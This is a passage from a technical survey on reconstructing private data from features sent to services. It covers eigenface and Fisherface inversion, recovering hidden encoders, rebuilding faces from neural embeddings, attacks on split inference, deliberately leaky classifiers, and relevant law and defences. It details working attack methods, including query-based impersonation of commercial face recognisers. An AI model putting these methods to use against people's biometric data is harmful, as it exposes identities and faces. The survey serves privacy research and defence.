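- S_B = Σᵢ Nᵢ(μᵢ − μ)(μᵢ − μ)ᵀ measures how far each person's average face μᵢ lies from the overall mean. Nᵢ is the number of photographs of person i.
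- S_W = Σᵢ Σₓ (x − μᵢ)(x − μᵢ)ᵀ measures how much the photographs x of each person differ from that person's own average.

The Fisherface encoder is the matrix W that maximises

|WᵀS_BW| / |WᵀS_WW|

where the bars denote the determinant, a measure of total spread. A large ratio means that different people end up far apart and photographs of the same person end up close together. For c people, W needs at most c − 1 columns. There are far fewer photographs than pixels, which makes the ratio impossible to compute directly, so the program first shortens the images with ordinary principal component analysis.

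Belhumeur and colleagues compared the two methods and also tried eigenfaces without the first three, which often represent lighting. The table gives the share of images misclassified, with the number of coefficients in brackets.

| Test | Eigenfaces | Eigenfaces without the first three | Fisherfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, trained with frontal light, tested with light from 45° | 41.5% (10) | 27.7% (10) | 4.6% (4) |
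| Sixteen people, varied light, expression and glasses | 24.4% (30) | 15.3% (30) | 7.3% (15) |
| Is the person wearing glasses? | 52.6% (10) | not tested | 5.3% (1) |

Even when the training set for the first test also included images lit from 75°, recognition with ten eigenfaces got 33.9% of the same test images wrong, while Fisherfaces made no mistakes. The tests used very small groups of people, and Belhumeur and colleagues made no claim about large databases.

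#### Do they reveal less?

In terms of squared error, they do. Fisherfaces are also a linear encoder, so an attacker who knows W and has enough photographs of other people to estimate C can compute the best linear reconstruction:

x̂ = μ + CW(WᵀCW)⁻¹y

With W = U this reduces to μ + Uy. Eigenfaces have the smallest possible average error for a given number of coefficients, so Fisherfaces can at best match them. Fisherface encodings usually have fewer coefficients too. Anyone who holds enough eigenface coefficients can compute the Fisherface coefficients from them, as the encoder does, but can't recover the eigenface coefficients from the Fisherface ones.

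However, an attacker could do without most of what Fisherfaces lose. Belhumeur and colleagues note that the method discounts the area around the mouth, which changes with expression, and relies on the nose, cheeks and brow, which are stable. A face rebuilt from these numbers should therefore have vague lighting and a fairly average mouth, but keep some identifying features. An attacker with a labelled photograph of the victim doesn't need to rebuild the face, because Fisherfaces are better for recognition than eigenfaces.

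Dropping the first three eigenfaces has a similar effect. These are the directions with the most variance, so dropping them increases the squared reconstruction error more than dropping any other three would. Yet the recognition error rate fell from 41.5% to 27.7%. Judged by squared error, the features became more private, even though they identified people more accurately.

The glasses test is much more encouraging for privacy. A single number was enough to tell whether the person wore glasses in about 95% of the images. The best linear reconstruction from that number is the mean face plus a multiple of one fixed pattern, presumably a stronger or weaker trace of glasses, so it can't reveal much about the wearer. How much a Fisherface encoder hides therefore depends on what it was built to classify, and identity is about the worst choice for privacy. The limit of c − 1 numbers also gives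 less protection as the number of people grows. An encoder for 16 people can keep at most 15 numbers, but one for 1,000 people can keep 999, far more than the 50 Kirby and Sirovich used to produce their likenesses.

*Discriminant-component eigenfaces for privacy-preserving face recognition* (Chanyaswad, Chang and colleagues, 2016) proposed a close relative of Fisherfaces as a defence because ordinary eigenfaces "do not protect the privacy of user data". The method, discriminant component analysis, also looks for directions that separate the labelled classes, but adds adjustable constants called ridge parameters. *A compressive multi-kernel method for privacy-preserving machine learning* (2021) explains that discriminant component analysis, too, needs only n − 1 numbers to reach its full power to separate n classes.

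Chanyaswad and colleagues say that this allows accurate face recognition "without compromising privacy of the data owners". That is reasonable if privacy means that nobody can recover a faithful photograph, but it can't be right if privacy includes the person's identity, because the features are meant to reveal it. A variant in *Desensitized RDCA Subspaces for Compressive Privacy in Machine Learning* (2017) also takes the private label into account. On one set of faces, it reduced predictions of that label to guesswork and lowered accuracy on the intended task by only 0.04%. The two labels must have been largely unrelated for the loss to be so small, and a service that needs to know who someone is can't remove identity in the same way.

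## Recovering faces when the encoder is hidden or is a neural network

A service that uses eigenfaces cannot protect stolen coefficients by keeping the mean face μ and the eigenfaces U secret if the attacker can run the encoder on their own pictures. A few thousand small pictures are enough to work out U exactly, and a few hundred photographs are enough to reconstruct faces well from their coefficients.

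### Working out a secret encoder

Multiplying out the encoder y = Uᵀ(x − μ) gives

y = Ax + b

where A = Uᵀ and b = −Uᵀμ. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, which makes the encoder an affine function. With d pixels and k coefficients, A and b contain k(d + 1) unknown numbers. Each picture and its vector provide k equations, so d + 1 pairs determine the encoder exactly, as long as none of the pictures is a mixture of the others with weights that add up to 1.

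The easiest set to use is an all-black picture and d pictures that each have a different pixel lit. The encoder returns b for the black picture. Subtracting b from the vector for pixel j and dividing by that pixel's brightness gives column j of A. For the four-pixel face in the last section, the encoder returns (0, 0) for the black picture, and lighting each pixel in turn to 100 gives (50, 50), (50, −50), (−50, 50) and (−50, −50). Dividing the first entries of these four vectors by 100 gives u₁ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), and dividing the second entries by 100 gives u₂.

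Kirby and Sirovich's images had 4,641 pixels, so an attacker would need 4,642 pictures. A service might reject pictures that contain no face, but photographs of faces also work. However, faces are so alike that small rounding errors in the vectors can become large errors in A.

The attacker can't recover all of μ from the pairs, because b depends only on the part that the eigenfaces can represent. The attacker can take the rest from an average of public photographs. In the four-pixel example, b doesn't depend on the overall brightness of the mean face. An attacker who guesses 110 for every pixel of the mean face rebuilds (145, 125, 95, 75), which is 5 too bright at every pixel, whereas the result with the true mean was 5 too dark.

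### Fewer pairs and secret rotations

An attacker can also skip the encoder and estimate the decoder directly, by fitting

x ≈ m + By

to the pairs by least squares. Each pixel now has only k + 1 unknowns. With 50 coefficients, 51 pairs are enough to fit some decoder, and a few hundred should give a good one. As the number of pairs grows, and if the photographs resemble the encoder's training set, B approaches U and m approaches μ. The attacker therefore ends up with the best linear decoder, including the mean face. If faces followed a multivariate bell curve, which they do only roughly, 500 pairs would bring the average squared error to within about 11% of that decoder's.

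Multiplying the coefficients by a secret rotation R before sending them does not prevent this. A rotation preserves the distances between vectors, so recognition works as well as before. But the new encoder, RUᵀ(x − μ), is still affine, and the same fit now gives B = URᵀ. Applying B to a rotated vector gives URᵀ(Ry) = Uy, the same result as without the rotation. Any other invertible matrix fails for the same reason.

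An attacker with a large leaked database may need almost no pairs of photographs and vectors. The covariance matrix of the rotated vectors is RΛRᵀ, where Λ holds the eigenvalues, so its eigenvectors are the columns of R up to sign. If the attacker estimates μ and U from public photographs, a single photograph with its vector could in principle determine the signs. In practice, some eigenvalues may be too close together for the attacker to separate their eigenvectors cleanly.

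Using a different secret rotation for each person is much stronger, because pairs made with one key don't help an attacker reverse another. The service then has to protect the keys as carefully as it would have protected the photographs.

### A test on six methods

Lumbut and Ponnoprat trained a neural network to reverse six methods that reduce each image to two numbers. Scientists often publish the results as plots, with one point per image. The six methods were:

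- **PCA**, or principal component analysis, which here keeps the first two coefficients.
- **Isomap**, which places images so that distances on the plot match distances measured through chains of similar images.
- **Sparse random projection**, which takes weighted sums of the pixels with random weights, most of them zero.
- **Multidimensional scaling (MDS)**, which tries to match the direct distances between images.
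- **t-SNE and UMAP**, which mainly try to keep similar images close together.

PCA and Isomap give the same result every time, while the other four start from random choices.

The attacker knows the method and has the whole plot and every plotted image except one. Lumbut and Ponnoprat admit that this is unrealistic, but a defence that withstands such an attacker should also withstand weaker ones. To prepare the attack, they added a similar public image to the known images, ran the method on the whole set and stored the resulting plot with the public image. They did this for 4,000 public images and trained the network to produce the added image from the plot. They reserved a fifth of the network's first layer for the two coordinates of the missing image, so that the other points don't outweigh them.

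The experiments used handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and chest X-rays reduced to 64 × 64. The table gives the mean squared error for digits when the attacker knew 199 other images. The network from earlier work on reconstruction treats all the points alike.

| Method | Random start? | Error, new network | Error, older network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | No | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| Isomap | No | 0.055 | 0.068 |
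| MDS | Yes | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| t-SNE | Yes | 0.074 | 0.077 |
| UMAP | Yes | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Sparse random projection | Yes | 0.082 | 0.079 |

The digits rebuilt from PCA and Isomap closely resembled the originals. The rebuilt X-rays were much worse for every method, though PCA was still the easiest to attack. The attack on PCA improved when the attacker knew more digits, but the attack on Isomap got worse when the attacker knew 499 or more. Lumbut and Ponnoprat explain that a longer input needs a larger network and more training examples.

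They recommend randomised methods where privacy matters. The results only weakly support this, because an attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with privacy. In the sparse random projection they describe, each output depends on one pixel on average, and about 37% depend on none. This does protect privacy, but by discarding nearly the whole image. The randomness adds little protection, since an attacker who knows hundreds of images and their outputs could work out the weights as above.

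The failures against the other three methods probably reflect weaknesses in the attack more than the privacy of the methods. Two runs of MDS can produce the same plot rotated or mirrored. An attacker could line up the known images in every plot before training, but this network had to learn to handle the differences itself. With t-SNE and UMAP, the attacker already has the images plotted closest to the missing one, and copying the nearest would often give the right digit. Lumbut and Ponnoprat report neither attack. They also don't give the error from always answering with the average digit, so it is unclear whether the networks learned anything useful about the missing images.

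As a defence, Lumbut and Ponnoprat tried adding random noise to the digits before reducing them. At high noise levels, the images rebuilt from PCA and Isomap were completely distorted. Those rebuilt from the other four methods still had digit-like shapes but looked little like the originals. However, the attacker's network was trained only on clean examples, and an attacker who knew about the noise would include it in training. The noise was also extremely strong. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, as the error scores suggest, even the weakest noise had a standard deviation twice the range from black to white. Lumbut and Ponnoprat did not test whether the noisy plots were still useful.

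### Neural face encoders

A neural encoder is not affine, so no fixed number of pairs determines it. But the attacker only needs to reverse the encoder for faces, not recover it. An embedding also gives the attacker more than two numbers to work with. Face embeddings typically have 512 or more, according to *Revealing Unintentional Information Leakage in Low-Dimensional Facial Portrait Representations* (Anderson and Martinetz, 2025).

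As with other features, the attacker can train a decoder on pairs or search for a matching input. A decoder trained only to match pixels tends to produce blurred faces, so attackers usually add a penalty for losing the person's identity. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, minimise

λ₁‖x − x̂‖₁ + λ₂ Σᵢ(1 − ⟨Fᵢ(x), Fᵢ(x̂)⟩)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt face, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two parts. The first part adds up the differences between pixels. In the second, each Fᵢ is a face recogniser the attacker already has. The angle brackets give the similarity between its embeddings of the two faces, where 1 means identical. Many recent attacks train only a small network, which translates the stolen embedding into an input for a ready-made face generator.

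In a search, the attacker uses a generator G that turns a short code w into a face, and looks for the code whose face has the embedding E(G(w)) most similar to the stolen one. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, a search took 111 seconds per face and a trained translator took 2.6 seconds.

With either approach, the generator makes up much of what the embedding lacks, such as the background and fine skin texture.

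#### Searching among eigenfaces

Eigenfaces can serve as the generator in an attack on a neural face recogniser. In *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025), the attacker never sees an embedding and can only submit a picture and receive a score for its similarity to the person on file. The attacker computes their own set of 1,024 eigenfaces from public colour photographs.

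The search starts from the mean face, with all coefficients c at zero. At each step, the attacker picks a random direction u, submits the faces with coefficients c + u and c − u, and receives the scores s₊ and s₋. They then update the coefficients to

c + ηk(s₊ − s₋)u/(2σ)

where k is the number of eigenfaces, σ sets the typical size of u, and η controls the length of the step. If the first face scored higher, the coefficients move towards it, and otherwise towards the second. The attacker makes ten short searches and continues the most promising one, for about 40,000 queries in total.

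Razzhigaev and colleagues tested the rebuilt faces on pairs of photographs, some of the same person and some of different people. They replaced one photograph in each same-person pair with a rebuilt face, then measured how often a recogniser classified the pairs correctly. Guessing would give about 50%. The attack below targeted ArcFace and did not use FaceNet in its search.

| Test set | ArcFace, real photos | ArcFace, rebuilt | FaceNet, real photos | FaceNet, rebuilt |
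|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (LFW) | 99.83% | 99.78% | 99.18% | 92.23% |
| Photographs taken years apart (AgeDB-30) | 98.22% | 98.10% | 91.55% | 82.00% |
| Front and side views (CFP-FP) | 98.41% | 98.14% | 95.74% | 83.23% |

ArcFace did almost as well with the rebuilt faces as with real photographs, but FaceNet did clearly worse. During longer searches, ArcFace similarity kept rising up to 45,000 steps, while FaceNet similarity levelled off after 20,000 to 25,000 and then sometimes fell. By then, the search was fitting quirks of ArcFace and no longer improving the likeness, so Razzhigaev and colleagues stopped at 20,000 steps. They caution that the rebuilt faces may lack fine details and unusual features, and that people may not find the likeness as good as the scores suggest.

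### Putting a name to a stolen vector

To find out whose face an anonymous embedding represents, an attacker can rebuild the face, submit it to a second recogniser that holds labelled photographs, and have a person choose among the closest matches. Wenger, Falzon and colleagues (2022) described this attack in *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* and tested four ways to rebuild the face. The best, a forerunner of the eigenface search, added soft blobs to an image and used eigenfaces to keep it face-like.

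The team tested this method on recognisers they ran themselves, and the true person was among the closest matches for at least 80% of the rebuilt faces. But both recognisers had been trained on the same photographs with the same objective, which probably made matching easier. The team then enrolled 5,000 people in two commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Rekognition, each of which returned up to five matches per face. The services found the right person for fewer than 5% of the rebuilt faces, and for many faces they returned the same few wrong people. That is still well above chance, since five random names out of 5,000 would include the right one 0.1% of the time.

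In the last stage, 200 people compared rebuilt faces with five candidates suggested by the team's own recognisers. With the best method, they identified the right person about 50% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If they did equally well with matches from the commercial services, the whole attack would identify at most about 2.5% of victims. An attacker would be unlikely to find one particular person this way, but could identify many people from a leaked database of millions, which would be a serious problem. Wenger and colleagues concluded that the law should treat face vectors as personally identifiable information.

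### Match rates in 2026

Reconstructed faces now match across recognisers much more often. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, the attacker has a complete stolen embedding and black-box access to the encoder. The attacker trains a three-layer network to convert the encoder's embeddings into ones that a public image generator accepts, then prompts the generator for a "front portrait of a person". The pose therefore comes from the prompt, not from the victim's photograph.

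The tests covered 1,000 people who were not in the training data for the attacker's network. Four separate recognisers scored the results, each with a threshold that accepts 1% of impostors. The first row below is for an ordinary encoder. The other rows are for HFCF, a recogniser designed to hide the photograph's visual content, with and without further protection for its embeddings.

| Embeddings under attack | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace |
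|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 99.2% | 93.8% | 65.7% | 76.1% |
| HFCF | 98.3% | 90.7% | 66.5% | 76.9% |
| HFCF with MLP-Hash | 82.1% | 54.7% | 56.5% | 71.6% |
| HFCF with SlerpFace | 79.4% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| HFCF with PolyProtect | 50.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 15.4% |

Against the ordinary encoder, the attack averaged 83.7% over the four recognisers. Without the translation network, it averaged 7.5%. HFCF did almost nothing to prevent the attack, because hiding the photograph from the server doesn't help if the embedding still describes the face. On smaller, lower-quality photographs, the attack on the ordinary encoder averaged 63.3%.

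MLP-Hash, SlerpFace and PolyProtect scramble the embedding itself. In this test, MLP-Hash used the same secret for everyone, while PolyProtect used a different one for each person. The shared secret failed because the attacker could learn from examples how to undo it, much as they could with a shared rotation of eigenface coefficients. PolyProtect resisted the attack much better on three of the four recognisers, but MobileFace still accepted half the reconstructed faces. The attack therefore appears far more successful when measured on MobileFace than on GhostFaceNet.

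Scrambling can leave other private facts exposed. Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues found in *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* that age, sex and ethnicity were still predictable after PolyProtect and two other schemes, one of which cuts the embedding into blocks and shuffles them. They assume an attacker who knows the scheme and each user's secret settings. Shuffling is a kind of rotation, so it removes no information.

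How well faces can be recovered depends more on what the encoder was trained to do than on the length of its vectors. George and colleagues ran four different attacks on ArcFace embeddings and got match rates between 67% and 100%. The same attacks got no more than a few per cent against four encoders trained for other purposes, such as matching images with captions or detecting copied pictures. Their threshold for a match was lenient, a similarity of about 0.1, while Kim and colleagues estimate that similar recognisers need more than 0.5 to keep false acceptances to one in a million. The low threshold makes the failures against the other encoders more convincing.

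But those encoders can leak identity even without a reconstruction. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, not to tell people apart. George and colleagues trained a simple linear comparison on CLIP embeddings of people outside the test set. On one set of celebrity photographs, it recognised 16% to 20% of same-person pairs while wrongly accepting only one in 10,000 pairs of different people. The figure for ArcFace was about 94%.

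### Convincing a machine and convincing a person

In August 2026, Kim and colleagues reported the most striking match rate. Their attacker has no embedding and can make only 100 queries, each returning a score for how similar the submitted face is to the person on file. Amazon's Rekognition, set to the strict threshold that Amazon recommends for law enforcement, accepted 92.8% of the rebuilt faces on the LFW photographs, and 95.2% and 96.9% on two other sets.

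The attack depends on the fact that good recognisers arrange faces in similar ways. The attacker computes embeddings of 100 probe faces with a public recogniser and submits the same faces to Rekognition. If P is the matrix of probe embeddings, z the victim's unknown embedding and s the list of scores, converted to a common scale, then

Pz ≈ s

The attacker solves this with a pseudo-inverse, as in direct inversion of MFCCs, and decodes the result into a face.

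The choice of probes made the largest difference. An earlier version of the attack used faces whose embeddings were at right angles to one another, and only 0.33% of its results passed the strict threshold. Using probes along the principal components of a large set of face embeddings raised this to 46.7%. On average, 100 principal components keep as much of an embedding as any 100 numbers can, which is also why eigenfaces compress photographs well. The rest of the improvement came from correcting for differences between the two recognisers and from a better decoder.

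Yet the rebuilt faces would not look like the victims to a human viewer, even though some scored higher than a genuine second photograph of the same person. The test also used Rekognition's scores both to guide the attack and to measure its success, comparing each rebuilt face with the same photograph that the attacker had targeted. It therefore shows that someone could impersonate a user to Rekognition, at least by submitting image files directly, but not that the attacker learned what the user looks like. Public recognisers vary more in how vulnerable they are. At a threshold of one false acceptance in a million, the attack succeeded between 33% and 89% of the time against three of them, but only 0.13% of the time against one with an unusual arrangement of faces.

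Anderson and Martinetz tested whether people could recognize faces reconstructed from far less information. Their encoders produced 32 or 40 numbers, meant to describe attributes such as expression or hair, not to identify anyone. The attacker had black-box access, trained a small network on pairs, and used a ready-made generator to draw the faces. Nineteen participants tried to pick the original from five portraits with similar attributes. They were right 42% of the time with 32 numbers and 36% with 40, compared with 20% for guessing.

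The study was small, and an older method that produced blurrier faces scored 39% in the second test, though with more wrong answers. Still, people did better than chance with little help from the listed attributes. The rebuilt faces also tended to show the right camera angle when the vector had no entry for it, and to distinguish brown hair from other colours when hair colour was not among the attributes. The exact values of the encoder's other outputs contained these details.

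## What a cloud service can recover from the features it receives

A company that runs a cloud service is better placed than a thief to reconstruct private data from its users' features. It usually chose or designed the encoder, so it has white-box access, and it can run the encoder on as many recordings or photographs as it likes.

### Who can read the features

When a phone sends features to a server, it normally encrypts them with a key that the two share, so someone who intercepts the transmission sees only scrambled data. The server decrypts the features on arrival because an ordinary classifier can't compute with encrypted numbers, so the operator of the service can still read them.

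After that, the features sit in the server's memory in readable form, and the operator's software may copy them into logs, backups or training data. Staff who investigate errors can read the copies, and an intruder can steal them. If the operator sells the business, the stored features may go to a buyer the users never chose. Attackers can also recover more from stored features as reconstruction tools improve. For example, MFCCs that a service logged in 2003 can be turned into better speech today because vocoders have become much better.

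Researchers usually assume that a cloud service's operator is "honest but curious", meaning it does its job correctly but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. *DecoyFace* (2026) distinguishes this operator from an outsider who intercepts features on their way to a face recognition server. Much of the research concerns the outsider, but the operator is the more realistic threat where encryption protects the features in transit.

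### When the phone sends MFCCs

ETSI's distributed speech recognition keeps the recording on the phone but protects privacy poorly. Professional transcribers got more than 99% of words right in speech rebuilt from the extended features.

Which information counts as a leak depends on the service. A dictation service needs the user's words, so the leak is the voice itself, which carries clues to identity, health and mood. A service that detects only anger or coughs doesn't need the words, but frame-by-frame MFCCs contain most of them.

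A test by Wu and colleagues suggests that the basic ETSI features can reveal a speaker's sex even though they blur the pitch. They shifted every utterance to the same average pitch but kept the formants. A classifier trained on ordinary speech then got the speaker's sex right only 59% of the time, close to guessing. After further training on altered speech from one man and one woman, it was right 98.7% of the time. The altered recordings contained much more detail than 13 MFCCs, so the figure for MFCCs may be lower. But MFCCs keep the formants, and an operator has plenty of altered speech to train on.

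### When the device runs the first layers

A neural network computes in layers, each working on the output of the one before. In split inference, the device runs the first layers and sends the result to a server, which runs the rest. Engineers choose the split to save time, memory and battery power. The device usually runs only a few convolutional layers, which detect small local patterns in the image. Some earlier work presented split inference as good for privacy, since the server never gets the photograph.

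He, Zhang and Lee tested that idea in 2020 in *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge-Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems*. They used LeNet-5, a small network with two convolutional blocks and three fully connected layers, on images of handwritten digits. They tried three attackers with different knowledge of the device's layers, E.

The white-box attacker searches for an image x′ whose features match the stolen ones, z, by minimising

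‖E(x′) − z‖² + λTV(x′)

Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the second term favours smooth images. The weight λ sets how much smoothness counts.

The black-box attacker runs E on similar images and trains a decoder on the resulting pairs.

The query-free attacker can't run E but has the server's half of the network, S. They train a substitute encoder E′ so that S(E′(x)) gives the right label for their own images. S only works on features like those it was trained on, so training pushes E′ to behave like E. The attacker then runs the white-box attack on E′.

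| Attacker | After the first convolutional layer | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | 39.7 dB, 1.00 | 15.1 dB, 0.60 |
| Black-box | 40.7 dB, 0.99 | 20.8 dB, 0.80 |
| Query-free | 17.9 dB, 0.64 | 8.0 dB, 0.38 |

The first number in each cell is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the mean squared error in decibels. The typical error is 1% of the range from black to white at 40 dB, 10% at 20 dB and about 40% at 8 dB. The second number is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images. He and colleagues could recognise the digits when PSNR was above 10 dB or SSIM above 0.3, so even the weakest attack worked to some extent.

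At the deeper split, the black-box attacker did better than the white-box attacker, despite knowing less. This is probably because He and colleagues set λ to zero for these layers, so the white-box attacker had no information about what a digit looks like, whereas the black-box attacker's decoder had learned this from examples. As with eigenfaces, keeping the encoder's parameters secret adds little protection if attackers can still run the encoder.

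#### Splitting deeper

The rebuilt digits got worse as the device ran more layers, and much worse at the first fully connected layer. A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring values, while a fully connected layer combines values from the whole image and usually outputs fewer numbers. He and colleagues therefore recommend that the device run at least one fully connected layer, which requires more computation on the device. The evidence for this recommendation is limited, because they tested the full range of depths with the query-free attack, and a stronger attacker might still have recovered the digits.

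He and colleagues also tried to protect the features directly. Adding random noise worked poorly because keeping accuracy on the digits above 95% required noise so weak that the attacker still reached an SSIM above 0.4. Setting a random share of the features to zero worked better. On small colour photographs, it pushed SSIM below 0.25 and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8%. However, they do not report testing an attacker who allows for the zeros, for instance by matching only the values that remain.

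### Attacks on larger networks

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and describe each patch with a list of numbers called a token. A common version turns a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 tokens of 768 numbers each. That makes 150,528 numbers, as many as the image itself contains, and the count stays the same from layer to layer. Running more layers on the device therefore processes the features further without reducing how many numbers it sends.

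In *DRAG*, Lei, Chen and Chen (2025) attacked two widely used transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. They assumed white-box access, which is reasonable because many services use these public encoders unchanged. Their attack uses a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the attacker computes the picture's features and adjusts the picture to bring those features closer to the stolen ones.

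The table compares this attack on CLIP with the white-box attack of He and colleagues. The scores use a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales.

| Transformer layers on the device | 2020 attack | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 12 (all) | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Running more layers on the device protected the images much better against the older attack than against the newer one. The test used only 30 photographs, but the pattern was similar for DINOv2.

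Some of what the diffusion attack returns is invented. When Lei and colleagues replaced their generator with one trained only on pictures of bedrooms, the score at layer 12 fell to 0.40, about the same as for the 2020 attack. A plain decoder trained on pairs scored 0.74 at that layer, above the diffusion attack. But on a measure that uses another network to compare the content of the two pictures, the decoder scored only 0.67 and the diffusion attack 0.93. The features after the last layer therefore still determine a photograph's layout and content fairly well, but much of the sharp detail comes from the generator.

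*Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) proposes rebuilding pictures from features as a service rather than an attack, so that people can look at the pictures and other vision models can analyse them. ETSI similarly wanted people to be able to listen to rebuilt speech.

#### Removing or shuffling the features

Lei and colleagues also attacked a network defended by setting half of its feature channels to zero. The attack failed at first, with a score of 0.08, but the score rose to 0.46 when they made it ignore channels with unusually small values. A similar change might help against the random zeros in the 2020 study, although scattered zeros are harder to distinguish from features that are naturally zero than whole zeroed channels are.

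Another defence that takes little computation is to shuffle the tokens, since a classifier can often do without their order. In *Position Matters*, Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026) found that shuffling reduced the average SSIM of an ordinary decoder from 0.70 to 0.25. But the network adds a position code to each token at the start, and traces of it remain through many layers. The researchers trained a second network to work out each token's original position, put the tokens back in order and ran the decoder again. For features taken from many of the layers, the rebuilt pictures were then about as good as without shuffling.

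The quality of the rebuilt pictures depends heavily on the position predictor. Lei and colleagues' predictor processed each token separately and placed only 21% correctly after CLIP's last layer. That is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, but the errors still degraded their rebuilt pictures. Leggio and colleagues' predictor processed all the tokens together and stayed accurate much deeper into the network they tested.

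Dropping some tokens permanently removes information, so it protects better, but it also lowers accuracy somewhat. Leggio and colleagues' attack predicts the missing tokens from the rest. Its reconstructions were clearly worse at the later layers of a transformer trained to classify images, but their SSIM stayed above 0.5 at every depth of one first trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. How much a deeper split helps therefore depends on what the network was trained to do.

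Their own defence removes the position codes and retrains the device's layers to work without them. Combined with shuffling, it kept SSIM below 0.4 for the classifier, with only a small loss of accuracy. Also training those layers against a simulated attacker brought SSIM below 0.3 but reduced accuracy by a further 6 to 13 percentage points. An SSIM of 0.4 does not guarantee privacy, since a viewer may still recognise the subject of a photograph.

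### When the server trains the model to leak

So far the encoder was built for an honest purpose and leaked private data as a side effect, but a dishonest company could train it to leak. Malekzadeh and Gündüz studied this in *Vicious Classifiers*, using a setup that looks very safe because the user runs the entire model on their own device and sends only its final scores, one for each class.

The company trains two networks together. F is the classifier that users will run, and G is a decoder that the company keeps secret. Training F minimises

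β_C L_C + β_R L_R

where L_C measures classification errors and L_R measures how badly G rebuilds the input from F's scores. The weights β_C and β_R set the balance between the two jobs. With β_R at zero, the classifier is honest. The table shows the results with equal weights, on images that neither network saw in training.

| Images | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, leaking | SSIM of rebuilt image |
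|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.92 |
| Small colour photographs, 10 classes | 91.9% | 91.3% | 0.38 |
| Small colour photographs, 200 classes | 47.0% | 46.0% | 0.47 |
| Celebrity faces, yes-or-no attributes | 88.4% | 88.0% | 0.81 |

A customer who checked only the accuracy would notice almost nothing. Each score has many decimal places, and indicating the right class takes little of that precision. The rest can encode information about the picture, much as a few eigenface coefficients describe a face. Ten scores still can't encode every detail. For the colour photographs with 10 classes, SSIM reached only 0.47 even when Malekzadeh and Gündüz trained the pair for reconstruction alone. With 200 classes they could raise it to 0.69, but accuracy fell by about four percentage points.

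Converting the scores to probabilities makes reconstruction harder for the company but does not prevent the leak. For the digits, SSIM fell to 0.68 with equal weights, but rose to 0.90 when the company gave reconstruction five times the weight, with no loss of accuracy. Sending only the name of the winning class is much safer. With ten classes, the name carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is far too little to describe a picture.

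Users can inspect every parameter of F and still not see what it does. Malekzadeh and Gündüz propose checking whether F is close to the best possible model for its stated task, because a model that also performs a second task probably won't be. The check gives only an estimate and needs some labelled examples.

### What the law and standards require

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information that relates to an identifiable person. When deciding whether a person is identifiable, a company has to consider every means that it or someone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A practical reconstruction attack therefore weakens any claim that features are anonymous. Most services receive the features with an account or phone number attached, which usually makes the person identifiable without any reconstruction.

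Biometric data are defined more narrowly, as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural traits and that allow or confirm their unique identification. Stricter rules apply when a company processes such data to identify someone uniquely. These rules clearly cover face embeddings used for logging in. MFCCs for dictation are ordinary personal data as long as the company uses them only to transcribe speech, but the stricter rules would apply if it began using them to recognise speakers.

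Companies often replace names with codes before they pass data on, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that whether such data are personal for a recipient depends on whether that recipient can reasonably identify the people. The organisation that collected the data and can still link them to names has to treat them as personal. The case was about written comments, not features. A cloud company that receives unnamed face vectors might still try to rely on the ruling, but its argument would be weak if it could rebuild the faces and look them up, or match the vectors against others.

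ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard for protecting biometric information, is stricter. It requires irreversibility, meaning that nobody should be able to work out the original sample or features from a protected biometric reference. The match rates of recent attacks show that ordinary face embeddings fall far short of this requirement. But the standard covers references used to recognise people, so it gives little guidance on features that a phone sends for other purposes.

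Bridge2AI-Voice, a North American research project that links voices to health information, first released spectrograms and other derived data instead of the recordings, and described the derived data as low risk. Vocoders can turn spectrograms back into clear speech, so the safety of such a release depends mostly on who gets access, on what terms, and on what the speakers said.

### Services that never see readable features

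*PrivDFS* calls split inference "fundamentally insecure" against modern attacks. Even if that is right, cloud services don't have to be insecure, because the device can do the whole computation itself or the server can compute on features that it can't read.

#### On the device

The simplest solution is to process the speech on the device and send nothing. Phones have been able to transcribe speech without a connection for some years, and spotting a keyword takes very little computing power. The main drawback is that the model has to fit on the device. Wu and colleagues observed in 2021 that the best speech recognisers ran on servers, where companies could also keep improving them with users' data.

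Companies may also not want to hand over their models. Bittner, De Cock and Dowsley (2020), in *Private Speech Classification with Secure Multiparty Computation*, mention a network that cost between $61,000 and $250,000 to train. They add that a model can reveal examples from its training data, and that attackers who have the model can more easily find ways to fool it. Users still have to trust the app not to upload the recording or send scores from a model designed to leak information about it.

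#### Secure multiparty computation

With secure multiparty computation, several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to one another. Bittner and colleagues split each number into random shares. Suppose a feature has the value 7 and arithmetic wraps round at 100. The user picks a random share, 58, and sends the other, 49, to the company. The shares add up to 107, which wraps round to 7, but either share alone is consistent with any value.

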